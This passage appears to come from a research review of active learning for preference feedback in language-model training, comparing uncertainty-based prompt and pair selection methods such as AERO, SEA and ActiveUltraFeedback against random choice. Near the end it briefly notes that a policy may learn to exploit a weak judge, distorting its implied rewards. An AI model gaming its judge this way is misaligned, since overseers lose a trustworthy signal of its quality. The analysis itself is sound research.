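Suppose one response to a prompt wins between 85% and 90% of the time and another wins between 10% and 80%. The prompt's score is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, because the second response can't be the best even at 80%. If the best candidate for another prompt wins between 50% and 90% of the time and no other response has a higher bound, that prompt's score is 0.40, so the learner queries it first. The learner compares the response that has the highest upper bound with a random one.

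For a linear reward with d features, Mehta and colleagues prove that the final policy's shortfall on its worst prompt shrinks like d · log T/√T after T labels. In simulations, their method had lower regret than one that chose responses the same way but picked prompts at random.

One method for language models estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network (dropout) and measuring how much the predictions change. Researchers compared it with choosing prompts and responses uniformly at random, using GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. The method generally had the higher win rate, especially late in training, but they describe the results as noisy and ran few seeds. The two approaches also chose responses differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt selection.

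The printed formula for the uncertainty also fails to subtract the mean. If every version of the network assigned a token a 10% probability, the formula would give an uncertainty of at least 2.3 instead of zero. If the code does the same, the method partly measures how improbable the text is, much as the entropy rule does.

AERO provides a cleaner test. The current policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the one it scores highest. The entropy of the votes is zero if all the models agree and log 4, about 1.4, if they split evenly between four responses. Prompts with vote entropy above a threshold, which is recalculated for every batch, go to the judge. The ensemble labels the rest, using the pairs it is most confident about. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the judge's, so that it does not reinforce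 its own mistakes.

Llama-3-8B scored 44.4% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with AERO using 18,300 labels from the judge, and 40.5% when trained with online DPO using 38,400. With SEA, an earlier method with a similar ensemble, it also scored 44.4% but required 27,300 labels. Online DPO does not use the 20 candidates or the ensemble's extra labels, so its lower score does not show how much the choice of prompts contributes.

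Singhal and colleagues ran a version of AERO that sent the same share of prompts to the judge but picked them at random. The original AERO had a higher average win rate at every label budget, and it did better overall in each of the three paired runs. This is the best evidence among these studies that actively choosing prompts helps a language model. The comparison does not test how pairs are chosen, because both versions chose them the same way.

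A reward model judged the responses in these experiments, and it always gives the same label to the same comparison. Vote entropy can be high simply because several responses are almost equally good. The reward model still produces a usable label for such responses, whereas a person's choice may be close to random. Singhal and colleagues exclude pairs that the ensemble scores as close to even, but these experiments can't show how much that filter would help with human judges, because the reward model's labels have no randomness.

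### The same disagreement in control tasks

Years earlier, Christiano and colleagues also got mixed results on control tasks when they chose queries by ensemble disagreement. A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reported that the method did no better than random choice and slowed the reward model's updates, so the main experiments picked clips at random.

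*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated judges, found that choosing queries by disagreement or by the entropy of the predicted preference beat random choice, even though the judge called more of the chosen pairs equal. Spreading the queries as widely as possible brought no improvement. In *LEMUR* (2026), selecting the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates gave only a modest gain over random choice. The amount of behaviour shown in each query mattered more.

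### What could explain the conflict

The most important difference between the studies is probably how they use the labels. In ActiveUltraFeedback, labels on the most uncertain pairs produced a worse DPO model than labels on random pairs, but the same labels produced a reward model that was at least as good. DPO trains directly on the pair and seems to benefit from a clear contrast. This pattern fits the gains that Zhao and Jun, Cercola and colleagues, and DeepMind found with reward models, and the lack of a gain in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. AERO trains its policy with DPO and still gains, but it adds the ensemble's labels on clear-cut pairs.

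The source of the candidate responses also matters. When the responses come from 30 models, a wide estimated gap usually separates a strong response from a weak one. Responses from a single small model are more alike, so the widest estimated gap may reflect errors in the estimate. Even so, Feng and colleagues' best-and-worst pairs beat random pairs from the same model.

Oh and colleagues' rule takes its reward gaps from the policy being trained, while ActiveUltraFeedback and AERO get their estimates from a separate ensemble. If the policy learns to exploit a weak judge, its implied rewards become distorted, and the rule then uses them to choose pairs.

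Oh and colleagues could separate these explanations by adding an ensemble-based rule to their experiments and training both a reward model and a DPO policy on the labels. They have published their code, training settings and model checkpoints, so other researchers could run the same test.
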